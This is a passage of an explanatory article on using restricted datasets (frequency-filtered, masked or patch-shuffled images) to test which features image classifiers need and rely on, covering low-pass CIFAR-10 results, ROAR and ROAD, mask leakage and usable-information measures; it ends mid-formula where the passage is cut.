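# Training classifiers on restricted features to find out what they rely on

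## The basic experiment and the three questions it can answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network gives the right label for nearly all of a large collection of labelled examples, the training set. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of inputs labelled correctly, on a test set of examples not used in training. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, the accuracy expected from guessing (10% where ten labels are equally common).

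A classifier's high test score doesn't reveal which properties of the images it used. A photograph of a ship contains a hull, but also blue water, a horizon and fine pixel patterns that nobody notices, and any of these may occur with the label "ship" often enough to be useful. Each is a feature, meaning a property that can be computed from the input and may help predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines features formally for two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number (rescaled to have mean zero and variance one), and f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero. This definition includes features that people can't name or see.

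To find out how useful a feature is for prediction, a researcher can alter a dataset so that, as far as possible, only that feature still predicts the label, and then train a new network on the result. The altered data are called a restricted dataset, and the new network is called a restricted classifier. The ordinary classifier is trained on the complete data, and the researcher usually wants to explain its behaviour. People often confuse three questions about the feature: whether it is sufficient, meaning that a model given nothing else can predict the label; whether the ordinary classifier relies on it; and whether people can recognise anything in it.

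### CIFAR-10 without its fine detail

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, made a version of it with the fine detail gone. (The experiment also appears, with the same figures, in the doctoral thesis of one of the paper's two lead authors: Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*.)

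The researchers used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each colour channel of an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. A 32-by-32 image needs 1,024 patterns, ranging from a flat tone through broad, slow waves (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). The researchers kept the 16-by-16 block of weights for the slowest waves, a quarter of the total, set the rest to zero, and turned the result back into an image. This is called a low-pass filter because it lets only the low frequencies through. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reuses the filter with blocks of several widths, where a width of 32 gives back the original image.

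Training data can be complete or restricted, and so can test data, which makes four combinations.

- Complete training, complete test: the ordinary accuracy, and the baseline for everything else.
- Restricted training, restricted test: how well a network can predict the label when the kept feature is all it ever gets.
- Restricted training, complete test: whether a rule learned from the kept feature alone still works once the rest of the image is back.
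- Complete training, restricted test: how the ordinary classifier fares when everything but the kept feature disappears from its inputs.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report all four for three network designs of the time:

| Network | Complete training, complete test | Restricted training, restricted test | Restricted training, complete test | Complete training, restricted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
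| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 84.81% | 85.16% | 61.40% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 84.77% | 85.47% | 46.99% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 88.51% | 89.67% | 27.45% |

The paper discusses only the DenseNet row. A DenseNet trained only on filtered images scores 89.67% on the original test set, about 3 points below one trained on the original images. The DenseNet trained on the original images scores 27.45% on filtered images.

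That last figure comes from one network design and should not be taken as typical of CIFAR-10. The VGG-19 is less than 4 points behind the DenseNet on ordinary images but scores more than twice as high on filtered ones. Of the three networks tested, the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary images lost the most from filtering, but three networks are too few to establish a general pattern.

### Why one figure is 3 points and the other 66

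The two figures in the DenseNet row come from different networks, and the change between training and test runs in opposite directions. The restricted classifier is trained on filtered images and tested on originals, so fine detail that was absent in training appears at test time. The ordinary classifier is trained with fine detail and tested without it. The two figures are therefore not conflicting estimates of the effect of losing fine detail.

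The reason that adding high-frequency detail to test images does no harm is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and picks a label from the sign of the total. If the weights start at zero, the usual training method builds them by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. The filtered training images have no high-frequency component, so the trained weights have none either, and the high-frequency part of a test image adds nothing to the total.

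Because a DenseNet is far from linear, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had to measure the effect there. They used a measure from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately computed changes to an input that alter a model's prediction. They searched for the smallest such change built only from waves in a given frequency range, and they call its length the margin. A large margin means that the network is close to insensitive to that range. Margins were roughly similar across the whole spectrum in the DenseNet trained on original CIFAR-10 images, but far larger at high frequencies in the one trained on filtered images. Training the first network for a few more rounds on filtered images gave it the same insensitivity, and it still reached 90.79% test accuracy.

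Adversarial training had a related effect. In this procedure the developer computes a damaging perturbation for each training input and trains the network on the perturbed version. In symbols, training minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the network's error and the maximum runs over all perturbations δ of an allowed size. On CIFAR-10 this raised margins most at the high frequencies, much as if someone had filtered the training images. (Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a restricted dataset of a different sort, one meant to hold only robust features, those that still predict the label after any allowed perturbation.)

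Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the 27.45% by the position of the ordinary DenseNet's decision boundaries, the places where its prediction switches from one label to another. Filtering an image perturbs it by subtracting its high-frequency part. The boundaries are close to the image in the direction of this change, so filtering can push the image across one.

This seems right but incomplete. A small margin means that a search can find some small high-frequency change that flips the prediction, but filtering is one particular change that wasn't chosen to do that. The same paper reports that margins follow much the same pattern in all the networks tested on a given dataset, so it is hard to see how they explain why filtering leaves one network at 61% and another at 27%.

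The four figures show that little of the collapse comes from missing information. The ordinary DenseNet's accuracy falls by 65.6 points when its test images lose their fine detail. A DenseNet retrained on filtered images reaches 88.51% on the same test images, so the filter left enough information to recover all but about 4.5 of those points. The other 61 points were lost because the rule that the ordinary network had learned did not fit the filtered images.

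Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same kind of gap with a much cruder restriction. In ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every image with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the damaged ones, while networks trained on damaged images reached 63.53%. Because the deletion was random, the fall to near chance is hardly evidence that the network relied on any particular feature. Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, a drop in accuracy combines the effects of lost information and of test inputs unlike anything in the training data.

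### Keeping a feature and removing it

The new network can be trained on data in which only the chosen feature remains (keep-only training) or on data from which only that feature has been removed (remove-and-retrain). In the literature on ranking pixels by importance, the "feature" is whichever pixels some method scores highest. Hooker and colleagues call the removal version ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) pairs it with the keep-only version, KAR, for "keep and retrain".

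Training on the low-pass dataset is keep-only training for low frequencies and remove-and-retrain for high frequencies. It shows that the lowest-frequency quarter of the wave patterns is enough for 88.51% accuracy, and that a network does almost as well without high frequencies.

High frequencies alone predict the label fairly well. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also made a high-pass version of CIFAR-10, keeping only the 16-by-16 block of the highest frequencies, and trained a DenseNet on the two filtered versions together. It scored 57.29% on the high-pass test images, where chance accuracy is 10%. Removing the high frequencies lowers accuracy by only a few points because the coarse part of the image carries much of the same information.

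In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, nearly all the information needed to classify an image is present in both the low-frequency corner and the remaining frequencies. Training on the low-frequency corner alone did not reduce accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained and tested on images with that corner removed scored 98.71%, compared with 99.53% for one trained and tested on unfiltered images.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a blind spot in each design. Removing a feature scores it by how much the error rises without it, so two features that are perfect copies of each other both score zero, however predictive they are. Keeping only that feature scores it by how far it lowers the error below that of a constant guess, which undervalues features that work only in combination. For example, if the label is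 "yes" exactly when two coin flips differ, either flip alone predicts nothing, but the two together predict the label perfectly.

### Which combination bears on which question

Sufficiency is a matter for keep-only training. The direct measure is restricted training with a restricted test. Restricted training with a complete test adds whether the learned rule carries over to unaltered images, as it did for low-pass CIFAR-10, where all three networks scored slightly higher on the originals than on filtered images. Covert and colleagues call the underlying quantity universal predictive power. For a set of features S it is

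v(S) = (error of the best constant guess) − (error of the best possible model given only S).

No experiment has the best possible model, so a restricted classifier's accuracy is better read as a floor on what that model could achieve with the same features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not tune their training settings for the filtered data, and doing so might well have closed some of the remaining gap. Accuracy can also be too high because of leakage, which is label information that survives a restriction meant to exclude it, or that the restriction itself adds.

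Reliance is a fact about the ordinary classifier, and no restricted classifier can establish it alone, since that is another network with other weights. (Hooker and colleagues concede as much about their own method.) The combination that bears on it is complete training with a restricted test. In its usual form this is a suppression test: weaken one feature in the test inputs of a trained model and measure the loss of accuracy. Covert and colleagues define the matching quantity, model-based predictive power, as

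v_f(S) = (error of the classifier f's average prediction) − (error of f when it has only S).

Here f's prediction from S alone means its average prediction over the values the missing features could plausibly take, given S. The low-pass test is rougher because it sets every missing weight to zero. Zero is close to the average for any single high-frequency weight, but almost no unfiltered photograph has all of them at zero, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns.

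A gentler suppression test deletes one narrow frequency component at a time from the test images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, ran this test on networks trained on complete images, and on CIFAR-10 their ResNet-50 got most of its accuracy from low frequencies. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, also conclude that networks trained on full images mainly use the low frequencies, where images vary most. Neither finding contradicts the 27.45%, because a network can get most of its accuracy from coarse structure and still fail when all the fine detail is removed at once.

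Şirin and colleagues also ran the retraining design, and the two designs gave different results on tissue scans, textiles and other images where texture matters more than outline. The ordinary networks relied heavily on a few low-frequency components. Yet deleting low-frequency components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had been relying on features they would have done better without.

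None of the four accuracies measures whether people can recognise the feature. The low-pass CIFAR-10 experiment involved no human participants, and a restricted classifier's accuracy does not show what people would have seen. For example, Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to one band of high frequencies and got about 65% test accuracy. They describe these images as unrecognisable to the human eye and include a sample.

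A test with people is stronger evidence than a sample picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested networks and twenty participants on the same altered images. The participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among sixteen categories. When the researchers cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, people kept 76% of their accuracy on intact images and a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 28%. People might have kept more if they had been given longer to look.

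## Building the restricted dataset and checking what was removed

Burgert and colleagues shuffled the pieces of their photographs to destroy shape and leave texture alone. No operation on images is quite that clean. The shuffled pieces meet at sharp edges that the photograph never had, and each piece still contains a bit of the object's outline. Anyone who trains a network on such images needs evidence about what the operation took out and what it put in, so the procedure has more steps than filtering and training:

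1. Name the feature in terms that a program can compute. "Texture" is too vague, but "variation in brightness within small windows" will do.
2. Choose an operation g that keeps the feature or removes it, and set its strength.
3. Apply g to every training image and every test image.
4. Check the altered images for what should have gone, and for anything new that could predict the label.
5. Train a new network from random starting weights, and tune the learning rate and the length of training afresh on altered images held back from the training set.
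6. Repeat with several random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, and report the spread.
7. Score the average accuracy against chance and against a network trained with equal care on complete data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, write the training step as a formula:

f^(g) = the network f that minimises the average of L(f(g(x)), y),

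where L is the network's error on an input x with label y. If g leaves the image as it is, this is ordinary training.

Retuning for every altered dataset takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, but they tuned their settings only once for each of the three original photograph collections. This is fair for comparing one deletion with another, but less so for measuring whether the remaining features are sufficient, because settings that weren't tuned for the altered data can make the score too low. Random seeds made little difference in their case. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy on ImageNet varied by about 0.13 percentage points over five runs.

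The kind of training matters too. On a version of Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller relative of ImageNet) built to hold only non-robust features, Li and colleagues got 64.5% of the complete-data accuracy with ordinary supervised training. They got 14.1% when the network was first trained without labels to remove noise from images, and only a linear classifier on top of it was trained with labels. So a finding that a feature is sufficient applies to the kind of network and training used.

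### Filters, other models and restricted networks

The simplest choice of g is a fixed operation, such as a frequency filter, a mask at a set position, or a shuffle of tiles. Its rule is set in advance and uses no labels or trained network, so other researchers can repeat it exactly. A fixed operation only works when the restriction can be written as an explicit rule.

For many features, nobody can specify the operation by hand, so another model has to define it. Ilyas and colleagues made their robust dataset this way. As Li and colleagues restate the method, the researcher starts with a trained network and writes h(x) for the list of numbers in its last layer before the label. For each training image x, the researcher searches for a new image x_r that minimizes the distance ‖h(x) − h(x_r)‖, and gives x_r the label of x. The new image then holds roughly what the network extracts from x. The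 result is a robust dataset if the network was trained adversarially, and a non-robust one if it was trained in the ordinary way.

This reaches features that no filter can isolate, at the price of a definition that depends on one network's weights. That network has also learned the labels, and it may put more into the new images than the researcher intended. (Robust features can leak into data made from adversarial perturbations, for example, which matters for a later section.)

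A researcher can also restrict the network instead of the images. BagNets, for instance, classify an image from small patches and ignore how the patches fit together. This avoids the seams, blurred edges and filled-in holes that editing the images can leave. But a restricted network usually differs from an ordinary one in more than the features it can use, so a low score may only mean that it is a weaker learner. This approach also works only for restrictions that can be built into the network. Limiting a network to small patches is easy, but limiting it to the background is not, because the background's position varies from photograph to photograph.

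### Measuring what an operation did to the pixels

Before running suppression tests on trained networks, Burgert and colleagues checked their operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They compared each altered image with its original, both in greyscale, on four measures. The same check also works for training data.

- Local variance stands in for texture. The program cuts the image into windows of 11 by 11 pixels, takes the variance of brightness inside each, and averages. The score is the altered image's average divided by the original's, capped at 1.
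- High-frequency energy also stands in for texture. It is the share of the image's energy in waves above a chosen frequency, again as a ratio to the original and capped at 1.
- Edge similarity stands in for shape. The program marks how strong the edge is at every pixel and compares the two edge maps with a standard index of likeness, which is 1 for identical images.
- Gradient correlation also stands in for shape. It is the correlation between the two images' changes in brightness from pixel to pixel, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions.

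Two of the operations smooth the image. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A bilateral filter does the same but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it flattens surfaces and spares most edges. Burgert and colleagues report these values:

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
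|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Patch shuffle, 6-by-6 grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

The bilateral filter leaves about half the texture in place by either measure. A network trained on these images could use both the outlines and the remaining texture, so its accuracy would not measure how well it classifies by shape alone.

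Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter. Burgert and colleagues prefer the bilateral filter because it keeps more shape, but this advantage shows up only in gradient correlation. Edge similarity is practically the same for both (0.737 and 0.744). A researcher who cares more about removing texture than about preserving every contour could reasonably choose the blur.

The cap makes the two patch-shuffling scores of 1.000 hard to interpret as evidence that texture was perfectly preserved. Tile seams add sharp edges, which raise both measures, and ratios of 1.0 and 1.3 would both appear as 1.000. Burgert and colleagues list block-like artefacts among their limitations, and removing the cap would show how large they are. The shape scores are low but not zero, as expected, because each tile in a photograph 224 pixels wide is about 37 pixels across, large enough to contain an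 eye or a wheel.

All four measures compare the images in greyscale, so they don't detect changes in colour. A more serious limitation is that they measure differences in pixels, not how well the remaining information predicts the label. The half of the texture that gets through a bilateral filter might hold nearly all the label information that texture had, or hardly any. Similarly, a network could still classify nearly all the MNIST digits without their low frequencies. Image measures can show that an operation is too weak or does the wrong kind of damage, but to find out whether what remains of a feature that should have been removed still predicts the label, the researcher has to train a classifier on it.

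### When the shape of the mask predicts the label

The clearest case of such leakage comes from research on explanations. An attribution method scores each pixel in an image by its importance to a trained network's prediction. Many such methods exist, but they disagree, and nobody has the true scores to compare them with. Hooker and colleagues tested them with a procedure called ROAR. For each image in both the training and the test set, they replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. If the scores were right, the new network should do badly. As a control, they replaced randomly chosen pixels instead.

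Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show the benefit they expected from retraining. Each example has sixteen numbers. Four contain a faint signal that determines the label, and all sixteen contain the same much larger noise in different proportions. They deleted the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve without any signal. A linear model that was not retrained lost accuracy quickly, apparently because it had used those twelve to cancel the noise, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they started deleting the four informative numbers.

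In photographs, deleting the pixels rated most important by three common methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) lowered the new network's accuracy no more than deleting random pixels, and often less. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat the random control. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that the common methods are poor.

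*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another possible explanation. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the experimenter deletes it. Every picture that had its object on the left now has a grey hole on the left. The new network can read the label from the hole's position and score close to 100%, so the good method is rated poorly.

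Rong and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information. The entropy H(C) of a label C is the average of −log₂ p(C), the uncertainty about the label in bits. Mutual information, I(C; x) = H(C) − H(C | x), is the part of that uncertainty which disappears for someone who knows x. Write M for the mask and x′ for the image after deletion and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

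The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right, which the experimenter wants to measure, is the information about the label that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information about the label in the mask alone, and the last is the information about the label that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels are all filled with one fixed colour, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

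They then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 that received only the black-and-white masks, with no pixel values from the images, reached almost 80% accuracy for one of the eight attribution methods. The same kind of network reached 85% on complete images. A mask can hold this much information because the network that produced it had already classified the image. A high score on the masked pictures could therefore come from the mask alone, and the experimenter cannot tell whether it did. A network trained on those pictures may not use the holes, though, since the remaining pixels may offer much the same information.

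For keep-only training the consequence is an inflated sufficiency score. In remove-and-retrain the leak hides the damage, and a feature that mattered looks dispensable.

To make the filling hard to detect, Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each get a weight of a sixth, and the four diagonal neighbours each get a twelfth. Because missing pixels can neighbour each other, the equations for all of them are solved together. A small network trained to detect filled pixels was almost never wrong when they were filled with a fixed colour, but did much worse with this method.

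Deleting the most important pixels first should rank attribution methods the same way as deleting the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01, which means no agreement. With the new filling it was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call their method ROAD, for "remove and debias". It takes 33 seconds per attribution method, while ROAR took over an hour. The similar rankings justify skipping retraining when the goal is to rank methods, but not when it is to measure how accurately a classifier can predict from a feature alone, because two procedures can agree on a ranking and still give quite different accuracies.

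Later work has tried to prevent the mask from revealing the label. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks drawn without reference to the image or its label. Then H(M | C) = H(M), so I(C; M) = 0 and the mask carries no information about the label. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) starts with images that contain a planted pattern and replaces the masked pixels with those from the clean image, which leaves no conspicuous hole. Neither method can be used for every restriction. An experiment on backgrounds needs a mask traced around the object, or something cruder, and a traced mask shows the object's outline whatever colour fills it.

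Even a mask that contains no label information can mislead. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two random deletions on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half the area removed, retrained networks scored 70.99% on the images missing scattered pixels and 28.15% on those missing a rectangle. With 90% removed, the scores were 61.95% and 5.33%. Missing pixels are much easier to guess from their neighbours when they are scattered than when they form a rectangle.

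This affects ROAR. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps of several attribution methods without access to the image or the network, so the blurring could not add information about what the network does. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, because a blurred map deletes solid blobs instead of scattered dots. ROAD showed the same bias in 78 of 81 comparisons, even though it fills in the deleted pixels carefully. The percentage of pixels deleted is therefore a poor measure of how much information was removed. A sensible control for any masked dataset is a mask of the same shape and size in a random place. Neither paper's control provides this, because it deletes scattered pixels.

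### Scoring against chance and against complete data

Suppose there are four equally common labels. A network trained on complete data scores 85% and a restricted classifier 55%. The simplest score is relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = A_restricted / A_complete = 0.55 / 0.85 = 0.65.

It never falls to zero, because a network that learned nothing would still get 25% right and score 0.29. The share of above-chance accuracy recovered corrects for this:

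(A_restricted − A_chance) / (A_complete − A_chance) = (0.55 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.50.

The two scores are easy to mix up because Burgert and colleagues call both "relative accuracy". They use the plain ratio to compare networks with people and the corrected one to compare datasets. The choice matters a good deal for weak features but hardly matters when accuracy is high. For example, the DenseNet trained on low-pass CIFAR-10 gets 95.1% with the plain ratio and 94.6% with the corrected one.

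Burgert and colleagues set chance accuracy to one divided by the number of labels, which is right if the labels are equally common. But if 70% of a set of skin photographs show the same condition, a classifier that always predicts that condition scores 70% without using the photographs, so 70% is the figure to subtract.

Accuracy also ignores confidence. A network that gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and a network that gives it 0.99 count the same if both name it first. Usable information takes account of this, and it also makes explicit that a feature is sufficient only for some kind of learner. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin from encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory an encrypted message has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one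 from the other. For any realistic reader it has almost none. So they fix a family V of models, for example all the networks of one design, and define

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V can reach,

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label given input X, and ∅ is an empty input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

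*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives a way to estimate how much information about the labels a network can use from the inputs. The researcher trains one network on the inputs and another on blanks with the same labels, which teaches it only how common each label is. On held-out examples, the researcher averages −log₂ of the probability that each network gives to the correct label, then subtracts the input-trained network's average from the blank-trained network's. The blank-trained network already accounts for uneven label frequencies, so the result needs no separate correction for chance.

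In the example with four labels, the network trained on blanks gives each label a probability of 1/4, so H_V(Y) = 2 bits. Suppose the restricted classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 on the 55% of images it gets right and 1/4 on the 45% it gets wrong. Its average log loss is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 bits, so the usable information is 2 − 1.45 = 0.55 bits. A classifier with the same 55% accuracy but more confidence in its mistakes might give the correct label only 1/8 on the images it gets wrong. Its average log loss would be 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 = 1.90 bits, and the usable information would be 0.10 bits.

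That sensitivity makes the estimate depend on when training stops. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten rounds on SNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. By the last round, the estimated information had fallen to its lowest for every model, while test accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models assigned lower probabilities to correct labels well before they began to predict wrong ones. Anyone who reports bits should therefore stop training when the held-out probabilities are best. The estimate is also less reliable with small datasets and complicated families of models, and Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error that depend on both.

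Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when an operation removes part of the input. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of processing that increases usable information, and removing a distraction can do the same. A classifier trained on restricted data may therefore outperform one trained on the complete data, as happened when Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies from images of textiles and tissue. So a relative score above 1 is not necessarily a mistake.

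The measure works for text as well as images. Ethayarajh and colleagues altered the inputs of several language datasets to isolate one attribute at a time. In a popular hate speech detection dataset, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information about the label that BERT, a language model, could use. In SNLI, word order had only a limited effect on the task's difficulty.

A conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses, measures what one variable adds for a model that already has another. If W is the rest of the image and Z is the feature, this is H_V(Y | W) − H_V(Y | W, Z). Remove-and-retrain estimates the same quantity, so both miss features whose information is duplicated in the rest of the image.

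## Training on one band of image frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks can classify CIFAR-10 images well from coarse detail alone and fairly well from fine detail alone. Such experiments split images by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles a pattern completes across the image. Low frequencies carry coarse detail and make up nearly all of a cloudless sky, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as the strands in fur.

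### How the filter works

Most researchers use the Fourier transform, a close relative of the cosine transform described earlier. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, give the steps for one colour channel of an image X with height H and width W:

1. Compute the strength and position of every wave: F(X)[k, l] = (1/√(HW)) · Σ X[w, h] · e^(−2πi(wk/W + hl/H)), summed over all pixels. This gives a grid as large as the image. Rearrange it so that the average brightness is in the centre and frequency rises outwards.
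2. Make a mask M_r that is 1 within distance r of the centre and 0 elsewhere.
3. Multiply the grid by the mask and transform back: X_low = F⁻¹(F(X) ∘ M_r). For a high-pass image, use 1 − M_r instead.

Some researchers then rescale the contrast of the result.

The filter's cutoff radius r is measured in cycles across the image, and the share of waves the filter keeps grows with the square of r. In a 32-by-32 image, r = 4 keeps about 5% of the waves, r = 8 keeps 19% and r = 12 keeps 43%, and papers call all of these "low frequency". The same radius also removes a much larger share of the waves from a larger image, because horizontal frequencies go up to 16 cycles in an image 32 pixels wide and up to 112 in one 224 pixels wide.

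A mask that switches abruptly from 1 to 0 leaves faint ripples beside strong outlines, and a network could learn from those ripples. A gradual edge avoids them but lets through weakened waves from beyond the cut-off, which is a form of leakage. The mask's shape matters less, though a square mask keeps some diagonal waves that a circle of the same width removes.

Rescaling matters most for high-pass images. In natural photographs, the power of a wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of its frequency, so a high-pass image is almost uniformly grey. A network may learn poorly from such faint images even if they contain plenty of information about the label. Rescaling fixes this, but the network then learns from fine detail at many times its natural strength. Rescaling each image separately also erases differences in how much fine detail the images had, which might have helped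 the network tell fur from sky.

### What networks learn from one band

Jo and Bengio wanted to know whether networks learn what objects look like, or only statistics that training and test photographs happen to share. They used filters that they judged left the objects recognisable, with radius 11 for CIFAR-10 and radius 4.25 for SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. They also made a version of each dataset by applying one random mask to every image. The mask deleted each wave with probability 0.1. They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on each version and tested them on all versions.

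No network trained on a single version of the images did well on every test set. Accuracy varied by up to 28 points between test sets, and networks trained on the original images lost more than 18 points on low-pass images. Using deeper networks hardly helped, but training on all the versions together eliminated the gap.

Jo and Bengio took the gaps as evidence that networks learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. The gaps show that the learned rules depended on frequency content that people apparently don't need. But a network can fail on filtered images simply because it has never seen any, and the success of mixed training fits that explanation just as well. Jo and Bengio doubt that mixed training teaches a network concepts, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

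Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered both the training and the test images, so their accuracies measure sufficiency. On ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, networks scored above 30% on photographs reduced to blobs of colour. With severe high-pass filtering they reached about 50%, using detail that is nearly invisible to people. Yin and colleagues also tested milder filters, with square masks of stated widths:

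| Dataset | Filter | Share of waves kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass, width 15 | 22% | 92.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | High-pass, width 31 | 94% | 93.78% |
| ImageNet | None | 100% | 76.23% |
| ImageNet | Low-pass, width 45 | 4% | 70.82% |
| ImageNet | High-pass, width 223 | 99% | 75.00% |

The shares follow from the mask widths, assuming the ImageNet images had the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. With the low-pass filter on ImageNet, the network lost only 5.4 points of accuracy even though 96% of the waves were gone. The high-pass filters removed only the average brightness and a thin slice of other waves, so 75.00% is not the accuracy of a network that sees only fine detail.

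The filters also changed which kinds of image corruption the networks handled well. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the low-pass network scored 89.3% and the ordinary one 72.7%. Artificial fog mostly changes low frequencies, and on foggy CIFAR-10 images the low-pass network scored 81.9% and the ordinary one 90.0%. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on foggy ImageNet photographs from 57.2% to 64.6% but slightly lowered it on foggy CIFAR-10 images.

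*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) argues more directly that networks exploit high frequencies. It shows eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly both unfiltered and after high-pass filtering, but misclassified after low-pass filtering. The researchers selected these images, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

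They also trained networks on one band at a time, rescaled to the normal pixel range, and tested them on the original, complete images:

| Radius | Low band, training accuracy | Low band, complete test | High band, training accuracy | High band, complete test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

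Wang and colleagues conclude that what networks learn from low frequencies generalises much better. That is true for complete images, but these figures don't measure how well the high band predicts the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' network scored 57.29% when tested on high-pass images.

The radius-4 row shows how much the choice of test set matters. The high-pass training images kept 95% of the waves, yet the network scored only 20% on the original images. The originals also contain the slowest 5% of the waves, which hold most of an image's energy and which the network had never learned to ignore. A linear classifier trained from zero weights would ignore these waves, but a deep network may not, and they are strong enough to reduce accuracy a lot. Rescaling probably reduced it further, because fine detail is much fainter in the originals than it was in the training images.

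In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18's learning by testing it on low-pass copies of its own training images. With the true labels, it classified about 40% of the radius-4 copies correctly after one pass through the data. With randomly shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that worked on those copies, although with three times as much training it fitted the complete images about as well as the network trained on true labels. So the network picked up coarse structure early when that structure predicted the label, and with shuffled labels it memorised the images by other means.

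### Filling the empty band with another photograph

Deleting a band leaves images with an unnatural spectrum. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, describe alternatives with a single formula:

x_new = F⁻¹[F(x) ∘ T + b ∘ (1 − T)],

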